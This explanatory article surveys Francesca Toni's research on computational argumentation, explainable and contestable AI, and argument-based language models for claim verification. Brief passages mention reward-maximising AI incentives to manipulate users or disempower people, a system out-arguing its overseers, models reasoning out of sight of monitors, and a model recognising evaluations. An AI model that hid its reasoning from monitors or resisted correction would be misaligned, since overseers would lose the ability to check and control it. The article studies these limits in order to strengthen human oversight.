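# Francesca Toni on contestable AI and the definition of AI deception

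## Toni's research and the formal study of argument

Francesca Toni is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on explainable AI, which aims to give people usable reasons for AI systems' outputs. She uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that attack or support one another and computes which to accept. Since the early 1990s, she and her co-authors have applied it to reasoning with incomplete information, to decisions in engineering design and, more recently, to contestable AI, which lets people challenge a system's outputs on stated grounds and get them revised. She also co-wrote a 2023 paper that defines deception by AI systems in terms of belief and intention. Both lines of work are relevant to how much safety people can expect from transparency.

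Toni is Professor in Computational Logic and the founding leader of Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI. She also leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg), which she formed in 2010, according to Imperial College London's *Computational Logic and Argumentation*. Her largest recent project was Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations (ADIX), which ran from October 2021 to September 2026 on a €2.5 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. In her statement of its objective, in CORDIS's *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI*, Toni criticizes most research in the field for producing "shallow, static explanations" that reveal little about how a system reached its output. ADIX aimed for an exchange in which the system would justify its output, a person would question the justification, and the system would refine the output in response. Its test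 areas were healthcare and law. Brogan, in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*, quotes Toni as expecting that transparency "will enable users to better trust AI", which does not address whether the AI deserves that trust.

### Graphs with attacks only

The simplest version of the method has only one kind of link between arguments, which is attack. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on its position in this graph of attacks, not on its content.

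Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second replies that the first person's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side is ahead. The first person then adds that the second person's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. This third argument attacks the second person's reply and is not attacked in return.

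Dung uses two conditions to decide which arguments to accept. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. In the quarrel, the second speaker's reply is not admissible on its own because it doesn't counter the charge of terrorism. The first speaker's two arguments are admissible together. They also form the largest admissible set in the quarrel, which makes them a preferred extension, Dung's term for an admissible set that is not part of a larger one. Every framework has at least one preferred extension.

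A more cautious procedure builds the accepted set in steps. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, here only the charge of terrorism. It then adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend, which brings in the first speaker's original complaint. A further round adds nothing, so the procedure stops, and the resulting set is called the grounded extension. In this case both procedures give the same result.

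The grounded and preferred extensions differ when two arguments attack each other. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). This graph has two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion. Its grounded extension is empty, because the procedure for building it starts from unattacked arguments and there are none here. A credulous reasoner may therefore accept either conclusion, while a sceptical one accepts neither. The graph doesn't determine which kind of reasoning to use, so whoever builds a system on it has to choose.

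### Assumption-based argumentation

Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given, but a working system has to obtain them. Toni's early work offered one way to do this and also influenced Dung's theory. Around 1991 Dung had proposed a way to interpret logic programs, which treat "not p" as true when the program fails to prove p. Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Toni then pointed out that this interpretation amounted to a theory of argument. In his 1995 paper, Dung credits their observation as a major source of inspiration.

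The influence soon ran the other way. Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski (1993), in *An assumption-based framework for non-monotonic reasoning*, drew on an earlier version of Dung's general theory and rebuilt it with assumptions as the basic unit. The fullest early statement came four years later, when Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues (1997), in *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning*, presented the framework with Kowalski and Toni among the four authors. It has these parts:

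- a language and a set of inference rules;
- a theory, meaning the sentences one already believes;
- a set of assumptions that one may add to the theory;
- for each assumption, a sentence that counts as its contrary.

A set of assumptions attacks an assumption when the assumption's contrary can be derived from the set together with the theory. Admissibility is much the same as in Dung's work, in that an admissible set must not attack itself and must counterattack every set that attacks it.

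The paper's main example is the principle that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. The theory contains the rule "X is innocent if not guilty", where "not guilty" is an assumption and "guilty" is its contrary. Without evidence, nobody can derive "guilty", so the assumption holds and innocence follows. If the prosecution adds facts from which "guilty" follows, the assumption fails and innocence no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove a conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic and handles the principle badly. If the principle is written as "if not guilty, then innocent", nobody can derive innocence until the defence has established that the accused is not guilty.

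The notion of conflict became more general between the two papers. In the 1993 version, a set of assumptions attacked another by deriving something logically inconsistent with one of its members. The 1997 version drops that requirement and lets whoever models a problem state what counts as the contrary of each assumption. This made the framework general enough for Bondarenko and colleagues to show that default logic, logic programming, autoepistemic logic (which models reasoning about one's own beliefs) and several others are special cases of it. They also criticised the standard interpretation that most of these logics shared, which requires an acceptable set to attack every assumption it leaves out. They call this "unnecessarily opinionated" because it forces a position on questions irrelevant to the conclusion. The standard interpretation also gives no acceptable set for the single rule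 "p if not p", whereas under admissibility one simply doesn't assume "not p".

Toni worked with collaborators at every stage, from the 1990s observation about logic programs to the general framework. The framework is useful for explanation because each argument becomes a derivation that a reader can check line by line, and each attack must deny a specific assumption.

### Adding support and numbers

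Many disputes do not fit a format of attacks and yes-or-no verdicts, because evidence can also support a claim and some evidence counts for more. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) allows for both. It is a graph with two kinds of link, attack and support, in which every argument starts with a base score, usually between 0 and 1. A rule then calculates each argument's strength from its base score and its attackers and supporters.

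The rule that Toni's group has used most comes from engineering design, where teams record the options for a design question along with the points for and against each. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced it under the name DF-QuAD. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate the rule, which has two steps. The first combines the strengths s₁, s₂, …, sₙ of all the attackers into a single force:

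A = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

With no attackers, A is 0. The same formula applied to the supporters gives a force S. The second step moves the base score b according to the difference between the two:

- if A is at least as large as S, the strength is b − b × (A − S);
- if S is larger, the strength is b + (1 − b) × (S − A).

Attack thus removes a share of the distance down to 0, and support covers a share of the distance up to 1.

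For example, the claim "the bridge can reopen today" might have a base score of 0.5. The argument that an inspection found no cracks (strength 0.8) supports the claim, and the argument that one pier was not inspected (strength 0.6) attacks it. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If someone also objects that heavy rain is forecast (strength 0.5), the combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which cancels the support and returns the claim to 0.5. If instead an engineer answers the first objection by arguing that divers examined the pier last week (strength 0.5), that objection drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the claim rises to 0.75.

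In a graph without cycles, the calculation starts at the outermost arguments and works inwards. Rago and colleagues illustrate this with a real design question, whether a building's management system or its users should control the ventilation in a room. Every node has a base score of 0.5. Two arguments support the management system, that it saves energy and that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the second of these, including one that the building's target market is young professionals. Their combined force of 0.875 cuts the score of the argument about elderly occupants to 0.0625. That argument now adds almost nothing, so the management system's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.77, compared with 0.75 from the energy saving alone. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so its score stays at 0.5.

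The "DF" in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free". Under the older QuAD rule, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, then jump to a comparatively high value when someone added one very weak supporter. Under DF-QuAD, if an argument has a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1, adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises the argument's strength from 0 to only 0.005. Rago and colleagues thought each rule might suit some applications.

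Under DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 brings the combined attack to its maximum, so further attackers change nothing. An unopposed attacker close to 1 also drives its target close to 0 whatever the target's base score, as *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) points out. In the bridge case, one objection rated at 0.99 would bring a claim that began at 0.95 close to 0 if nothing supported the claim. The same paper finds that under a rival rule, the quadratic energy rule, an argument whose base score is near 0 or 1 hardly moves. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts both among the most popular rules and compares them by their formal properties. There is no neutral choice between them, and the final number depends partly on which rule is used.

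Strengths are also harder to compute when arguments attack each other in a circle, because there is no outermost argument to start from and one has to solve for all the strengths at once. Rago, Čyras and Toni sketched a proof that a solution always exists when all base scores are 0.5, but only conjectured that it is unique. Most applications avoid cycles by using trees.

A decade later, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) still uses the rule for its main experiments and notes that a fixed graph with fixed base scores always yields the same strengths. Anyone who doubts the 0.6 for the bridge can therefore recompute it. But recomputing it doesn't check the inputs, so if the 0.8 for the inspection is a guess, the 0.6 is a guess too.

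### Argument graphs as explanations

A graph of this kind explains its result fairly directly, because a reader can see which considerations went in and measure the effect of each. Without the inspection, the bridge claim would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and without the objection about the pier it would rise to 0.9, so the inspection mattered somewhat more. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the result came about, because the graph itself produced the result.

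A neural network is a harder case because it produces its output by multiplying and adding thousands of numbers that nobody wrote down as arguments. One common way to explain a network is to change its inputs and observe how the output responds. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni object in *SpArX* (2023) that an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs and still misdescribe how it works. Their method starts from the structure of a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of network in which layers of artificial neurons pass signals forward. Each neuron becomes an argument whose strength is the neuron's activation. A connection becomes a support if its weight is positive and an attack if its weight is negative. The translation is exact when the rule for computing strengths copies the network's arithmetic, which DF-QuAD does not.

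An exact translation is also as large as the network and no easier to read, so SpArX shrinks the network first. It groups neurons in the same layer that respond similarly to the data, merges each group into one neuron, and translates the smaller network into a graph. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, by Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The network's two hidden layers, of two and three neurons, each shrink to a single node.

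Merging arguments loses some of the faithfulness that motivated the method. Peacock and colleagues, including Toni, measured the loss on four standard datasets. They scored every argument by its influence on the output before and after compression, then compared the two rankings. The overall order changed little, with rank correlations mostly above 0.85, but the most influential arguments were preserved less well. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, 93% of the top ten stayed in the top ten at the lightest compression and 53% at the heaviest. The team calls this good preservation, which is generous for the heaviest compression, where about half of the ten most important arguments were replaced. But it concludes that the influence of individual attacks and supports is poorly preserved.

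SpArX's errors grow with the depth of the network because it compresses every layer using the original network's activations, so errors accumulate from one layer to the next. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, compress one layer at a time and recompute the activations before compressing the next. On a breast cancer dataset, with a network of 20 hidden layers, this reduced the output error by about a fifth, but the mismatch in internal activations by only 6%.

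All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and even with better compression, the nodes in a SpArX graph would be hard to dispute because each one is a cluster of neurons. A reader can label a cluster with the input features that matter most to it but cannot easily call it false, whereas an engineer can dispute any node in the bridge graph because it is a sentence. Toni's later work with language models avoids this problem by having the models write the arguments in words.

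## What makes an AI system contestable

Pointing out a flaw in a system's reasoning helps a person only if the decision can then change. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, treat that change as part of what makes a system contestable. All thirteen authors, with Toni listed last, worked in her group at Imperial. This position paper sets out what such a system would need and argues for a way to build one, but reports no working system.

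They describe contestability in terms of five components. Three belong to the system under challenge:

- a model (M) that turns an input x into an output M(x), such as a decision on a loan application;
- an explanation method (E) that gives reasons for one output or for the model's behaviour in general;
- a redress method (R) that revises the decision-making when a challenge succeeds.

The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, needs a way to produce grounds (G), meaning the reasons or evidence behind the challenge. The challenger and the system being challenged also need a way to interact (I), which could be ordinary conversation or a formal protocol between programs.

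Leofante and colleagues expect the contested system to assess the grounds itself, and none of the five components is an independent judge. A bank's software would therefore decide complaints about itself. This gives the system's builder a good deal of control over which challenges succeed. In Dung's theory, for example, the builder chooses between sceptical and credulous acceptance, and that choice could settle a complaint in which the arguments on each side attack each other.

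### A loan refusal and three ways to challenge it

The paper's main example is a model made of three rules:

1. If an applicant is employed and has taken no career breaks, the applicant has continuous employment.
2. If the applicant has continuous employment, grant the loan.
3. If the applicant does not have continuous employment, refuse the loan.

An applicant who has a job but once took a career break gets a refusal. This result depends on reading "not" as logic programs do, so that "not X" holds when X can't be proved. Leofante and colleagues allow either this reading or the classical one. Under classical logic the rules would yield no decision on this applicant, because they don't establish that her employment was not continuous.

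She can challenge the output alone, by objecting to the refusal whatever the reason for it. If she learns that the career break was the reason, she can give grounds for her challenge, such as evidence that her employer encouraged her to take the break for training.

She can also challenge the reasoning that led from her details to the refusal by disputing the first and third rules as the model applied them to her. Suppose her break was parental leave. Once she sees the two rules, she can object that this definition of continuous employment disadvantages people who take parental leave.

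Someone can challenge the whole model without referring to a particular applicant. A bank manager or a regulator who reads the rules may notice how strict the first one is. They may also object that the second approves a loan for anyone in continuous employment, whatever they owe.

Redress in this case means rewriting the first rule to make exceptions for training and parental leave. The model's only inputs are whether the applicant has a job and whether she has taken breaks, so the bank would also have to start recording the reasons for breaks. The new rule would apply to every applicant with such a break, so one successful complaint could reopen many old refusals. Leofante and colleagues exclude the case where the bank has recorded a break that never happened, because correcting the record doesn't change the model.

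Redress is harder when the model is a neural network, because there is no rule to rewrite. Toni, Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn and Lucia Specia developed a method called FIND for networks that classify text. It shows the words that most activate each neuron as a word cloud. People then disable the neurons they consider irrelevant or prejudiced, and further training adjusts the network to do without them. In *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI*, a talk to a logic conference, Toni (2024) describes a test on short biographies of surgeons and nurses, in which the data had a gender imbalance. Crowd workers judged whether each word cloud suggested a surgeon, a nurse or either, and the corrected classifier was less biased. FIND partly solves the problem that a reader cannot easily call SpArX's clusters of neurons false, because the reader can still say that a neuron should play no part in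 the decision.

### What the explanation has to contain

The applicant needs no explanation to object to a refusal, but must know a rule to dispute it. Leofante and colleagues therefore hold that challenges to the reasoning or to the whole model require explanations. An explanation of the single case is enough to challenge the reasoning, but a challenge to the whole model requires an explanation of its behaviour across all inputs.

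Two of the most common kinds of explanation often provide too little information for someone to contest a decision. Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output, and here it would single out the career break. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the output, here having taken no break. The applicant learns from either one that the break counted against her, but not that it did so through a definition of continuous employment, so she has no reason to propose an exception to that definition. Toni (2023), in *Argumentation-based Interactive Explanations*, calls explanations of this kind "one shot" and contrasts them with mechanistic ones, which reflect how the system works internally.

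But a list of influential features is sometimes enough to contest a decision. If the list showed that the applicant's sex had weighed heavily, she would have strong grounds for complaint without knowing anything more about the model. Leofante and colleagues claim only that such explanations "cannot always provide grounds".

They also want explanations to be faithful, so that people can challenge the system's real reasoning. Suppose the applicant is told she was rejected because of the career break, when the model actually relied on her postcode. She would gather evidence about the break, the bank would add its exception, and her next application would still fail.

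They also ask for robustness, which means that people with similar inputs get similar explanations. Without it, two applicants with nearly identical records might receive quite different reasons for their refusals. Robustness can conflict with faithfulness when the model treats near-identical applicants differently, because faithful explanations then have to differ too. That inconsistency would itself be a reason to challenge the model.

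### Explainability, recourse and corrigibility

In her talk, Toni distinguishes explaining from contesting with a short dialogue about a mortgage. An applicant asks why her application failed, and the system replies that it would have succeeded if she had taken no career breaks. Most explainable AI stops there, but Toni's applicant answers that her breaks were maternity leave and asks whether the system is biased against women. Toni calls this second step contestability, and it requires the system to address the objection and to change if the objection is right.

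The system's first reply is also an example of algorithmic recourse, which tells people what they could change to get a different result. Recourse treats the decision as correct and leaves the applicant to adapt, which is little help when the obstacle is a past career break. In her slides, Toni calls it "a form of contestability". Leofante and colleagues accept that it offers limited grounds for a challenge, but object that it ignores the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because the data were incomplete. Their view is more convincing, since an applicant who follows the advice isn't contesting the decision.

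Corrigibility is closer to contestability. A corrigible AI system does not resist when its overseers correct it or shut it down. Leofante and colleagues accept that this can be seen as letting people contest a system's decisions, but they call the research on corrigibility narrowly focused. It deals with systems that maximise a reward and have incentives to manipulate users, ignore instructions or disempower people. Toni has also co-written work on such incentives. Contestability applies to far more systems, including a loan model with three rules and no incentives.

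However, corrigibility is a stricter requirement than contestability in one respect. Overseers must be able to stop a corrigible system even if they lose the argument with it, whereas a contestable system changes only when someone gives good enough grounds. A right to contest therefore protects the people in charge less than an off switch would if the system can out-argue them.

### Toni's case against black boxes

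In the talk, Toni gives four reasons to distrust black-box systems, which are systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they can't. These systems may learn unwanted artifacts, or accidental patterns in their data. Attackers may manipulate them, as when researchers got a vision system to read a stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign. They may be biased, and Toni gives the example of two people in their thirties, one employed and one self-employed, who get different decisions. They may also hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements.

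Contestability addresses some of these faults better than others. A person who suspects bias or spots a false statement can object and get the fault corrected. But a passenger in a car that misreads a stop sign has no time to object, so the remedy is to test the system before anyone relies on it.

Toni herself has said that explanation is not enough. In NIHR Imperial BRC's *Imperial experts answer key questions on the future of AI* (2023), a group interview published around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, the interviewer asked whether it matters more to explain an AI system's conclusions or to run them through a safety filter. She answered that both are very important. She gave the example of a family doctor using a tool that estimates cancer risk. The doctor would be more comfortable knowing that somebody had verified the tool and checked it for bias, but would still need to understand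 its reasons, because the doctor makes the decision about the patient. She linked this to two kinds of trust. Extrinsic trust concerns a system's inputs and outputs and may rest on verification, while intrinsic trust concerns how the system reasons and what knowledge it contains. She thought medicine, finance and law need both.

Another participant, the business professor Christopher Tucci, gave an example that supports her view. IBM's Watson system seemed to work well for cancer diagnosis and treatment suggestions at one American hospital but poorly at another. One explanation, among many, is that doctors at the second hospital wanted to understand the logic behind Watson's suggestions, and it was not set up to provide it. On regulation, Toni said that no country could deal with AI's problems alone and that "we are going to need globalised solutions".

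### Legal rights to contest

European law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Toni's slides reproduce in full, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, paragraph 3 guarantees the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The article does not cover a refusal that a loan officer has genuinely decided, because that decision is not solely automated.

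The transparency principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more demanding but not binding. It calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind an output, so that people harmed by the output can challenge it. The UK government's framework for regulating AI also lists contestability and redress among its five principles.

Leofante and colleagues cite these texts as reasons to build contestable systems. The law supports the aim of contestability but does not require the software itself to have a redress method. A bank, for example, could meet the GDPR's requirement by having an employee hear complaints and overrule the software. In her slides, Toni lists contesting an output with a human as a regulatory challenge, and contesting it directly with the AI as a challenge that may be regulatory, computational or both.

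Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the stand-alone uses that the Act's Annex III classes as high-risk. The compliance firm Secure Privacy lists credit scoring among them, so the right should help applicants who are refused loans.

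It is less certain when Article 86 will help. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this law moved the start of the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those obligations, which suggests that it kept the original date. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply until the end of 2027. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation before then. The GDPR's right to contest does not depend on the AI Act's timetable.

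### Whether faithful explanations exist for the largest models

The case for contestability assumes that a system can supply faithful explanations. This is easy for a loan model made of three rules, because the rules are the explanation. Many consequential decisions could be made with models simple enough for people to read. Faithful explanations are harder to get from the largest language models, and recent work at two leading AI companies suggests that researchers are not close to a full account of their reasoning.

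Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team at Anthropic had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call pragmatic interpretability. Both teams would have had good reason to continue if they had expected to reach full understanding soon, though neither change proves that it is impossible.

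Lindsey explains that the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is becoming less dependable, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If such a model refused someone a loan, its stated reasons could be clear and easy to dispute but leave out what decided the case.

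Methods that translate a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, into text are more promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe activations in words and the other to rebuild them from that description alone. The description therefore has to carry information about the activations. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that on one coding benchmark the method showed that the model registered 26% of the problems as an evaluation.

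This would help a challenger, since people can dispute sentences much more easily than numbers. But a description can be informative overall and still include false claims. Dubach notes that this happens, and that the descriptions vary with the layer of the network examined, so a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. An applicant could use such a description as a lead to investigate, but not yet as proof of why the model rejected her application.

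People can contest the outputs of the largest models today, but they have no dependable way to contest the reasoning behind those outputs. The alternative, which Toni's group has tried with language models, is to base the decision on arguments that people can read instead of leaving it to the network.

### Whether argumentation is uniquely suited

Leofante and colleagues call computational argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestability, and the loan example shows its appeal. In the assumption-based version that Toni helped to develop, the refusal rests on the assumption that the applicant's employment was not continuous. The original rules give no way to derive the contrary, that it was continuous, for somebody who took a career break, so the assumption holds and the refusal follows. Redress means adding a rule that employment with a break for parental leave counts as continuous.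 The contrary then follows from the facts, the assumption fails, and the loan is granted under the second rule. The same set of rules and assumptions explains the decision, shows the applicant what to attack and records the correction.

Some of the group's earlier systems worked in a similar way. In *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, Silverman describes a film recommender that represents its reasons as arguments for and against each film. A user who sees that a recommendation depended mostly on the director can reply that directors don't matter to them, and the system then gives every director less weight in later recommendations. Toni says in the same article that people should work "in symphony with the AI", so that "it's not just the AI in command".

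These cases support "ideally" but not "uniquely". Leofante and colleagues use FIND to illustrate a challenge to a whole model, but FIND relies on word clouds and further training and needs no argument graph. They also grant that other techniques from logic could help. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a given property, could ensure that a system functions correctly, and logic-based explanation methods could ensure that its explanations are faithful. Argumentation cannot guarantee faithful explanations of an existing neural network, because a graph drawn from the network is only as faithful as the translation from network to graph.

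Leofante and colleagues say that the evidence for their claim will have to come from future work that builds contestable systems using argumentation. They list research on explanation, redress and interaction separately, and expect combining these into complete systems to take considerable engineering. Modern AI systems would also need argumentation software that can handle much larger graphs.

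## Building language models whose answers can be contested

Toni's group has applied argumentation to language models so that people can contest the reasons for an answer as well as the answer itself. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic design in a system that judges whether a claim is true or false. A language model supplies arguments for and against the claim, and a fixed calculation on those arguments determines the verdict.

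### From claim to verdict

The system works in three steps:

1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt lets it decline if it has no convincing argument to offer. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those two.
2. The model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and these ratings become the base scores. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a rating from the model too.
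3. The DF-QuAD rule computes the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral called this false, both when asked directly and after reasoning step by step. In the argumentative version, it gave 0.85 to a supporting argument that the works were once controversial and 0.70 to an objection about the lack of precise historical records. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". A reader who thinks controversy is weak evidence of a ban can see the 0.85 and dispute it.

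### Accuracy on three sets of claims

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They used seven language models on all three datasets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. For comparison, they asked the same models for a direct verdict, a confidence rating, and a verdict after step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought).

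The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the two strongest models. The argumentative versions here use one argument on each side.

| Model and dataset | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model also rates claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
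| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the last two columns matters for contestability. When the model rated the claim as well as the arguments, the system did about as well as ordinary prompting. The neutral start gave lower accuracy in 21 of the 22 pairings of model and dataset. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher score, so the models were evidently not very good at writing and rating arguments. Freedman and colleagues suggest training models for these tasks might help.

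### Contesting the bridge claim

In the bridge example, the inspection (0.8) outweighs the objection about the uninspected pier (0.6) and raises the claim from 0.5 to 0.6, so the verdict is "true".

A user then shows that the inspection was out of date, and the supporting argument's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The attack now exceeds the support by 0.3, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 and the verdict changes to "false". Any score of 0.6 or less for the supporting argument would have changed the verdict.

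The user could instead leave the 0.8 alone and add "the inspection was out of date" as a new argument that attacks it. With a strength of 0.625, the new argument would have the same effect, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3. This method is better because it records the reason for the change and lets other people respond to it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such challenges can only move a claim's strength in a predictable direction. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The engineer's reply that divers examined the pier is pro, because it attacks an argument against the claim. Under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. Ordinary prompting doesn't guarantee this, since a chatbot may respond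 to an objection in many different ways.

The guarantee still allows a challenge to have no effect. If the bridge claim also faced an objection with a strength of 1, refuting the objection about the pier would not change the claim's strength. The quadratic energy rule satisfies a stricter version, in which a challenge always changes the claim's strength, though perhaps only slightly.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website where people can try this kind of challenge. The site displays the argument graph, lets users contest mistakes in it, and can draw on trusted external sources.

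### Corrections that carry over to other cases

A challenge to the bridge graph affects only that verdict. If the model makes the same mistake about another bridge, somebody has to correct it again. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this with ArgEval, a system that reuses the same graphs across cases. They call a method globally contestable if a challenge to one case can improve its results on others, much as rewriting a rule in the loan model would.

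They tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds a general argument graph for each of nine treatments, in which every argument has a condition. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from a description, the system removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

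The test set contained 360 artificial patient descriptions, which combined different ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. The correct recommendations came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of them, compared with 87.8% for the better of two language models asked directly. But the weakest version matched only 44%, because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to.

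To test global contestability, the researchers took a version that matched 80.1% and corrected its recommendations for one patient. The system had ranked a strong course of radiotherapy too highly, so they raised the base scores of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. They also clarified two descriptions so that the system would detect when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. The match rate over all 360 descriptions rose to 87.8%.

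This is a large improvement from a few edits, but the test made such an improvement fairly easy. The second correction concerned tumours of the thalamus, one of only three locations in the dataset, so it was relevant to a third of the descriptions. Even after the corrections, ArgEval performed only as well as the same language model asked directly. ArgEval's advantages were that people could inspect and correct its reasoning, and that it used far less computation.

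### Finding what would have to change

A person who wants a different result may not know which argument to challenge. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, including Toni, 2026) offers a way to find out. The user specifies how certain arguments should rank by final strength and which base scores may change. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores that produces that ranking, preferably with the smallest total change.

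In the bridge case, one can represent the threshold as an extra argument fixed at 0.5 and ask what would lift the claim above it. After the challenge, the claim stands at 0.35. It would pass the threshold if the inspection's score rose from 0.3 to just over 0.6, or if the score of the objection about the pier fell from 0.6 to just under 0.3. This suggests getting a new inspection or sending someone to look at the pier.

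Such explanations are harder to find in larger graphs. In a tree, each argument affects the claim through a single path, so its influence has one direction. In a layered graph, an argument may affect the claim through several paths, and raising its score can first strengthen the claim and then weaken it.

Kampik and colleagues ran a search on 400 random layered graphs. When it could adjust every base score, it succeeded at least 99% of the time. When it could adjust only the middle layers, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of graphs with three arguments to rank, but in only 24% to 33% of those with eight. When it could adjust only the first layer, it almost always failed. This last result is discouraging for people such as loan applicants. In a graph drawn from a neural network, the first layer represents the inputs, and an applicant could change only those. Some of the graphs where the search failed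 may have had no solution, and it may have missed solutions in others.

### Where the scores come from

The main objection to argumentative language models is that only the last step is transparent. The verdict follows from the visible graph, but the arguments and base scores come from an opaque model. If the model rated a loan applicant's evidence of steady work at 0.3 because of her postcode, the graph would show the 0.3 but not the postcode. Freedman and colleagues criticise an earlier method for relying on an opaque model that cannot provide guarantees, yet their own system relies on one for every score. They argue in its defence that users can at least see and override each score.

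With *MArgE*, another system from Toni's group, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce dependence on any single model. Three small language models each write a tree of arguments about a claim. The system joins the trees and can merge arguments that mean nearly the same thing. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, rates each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

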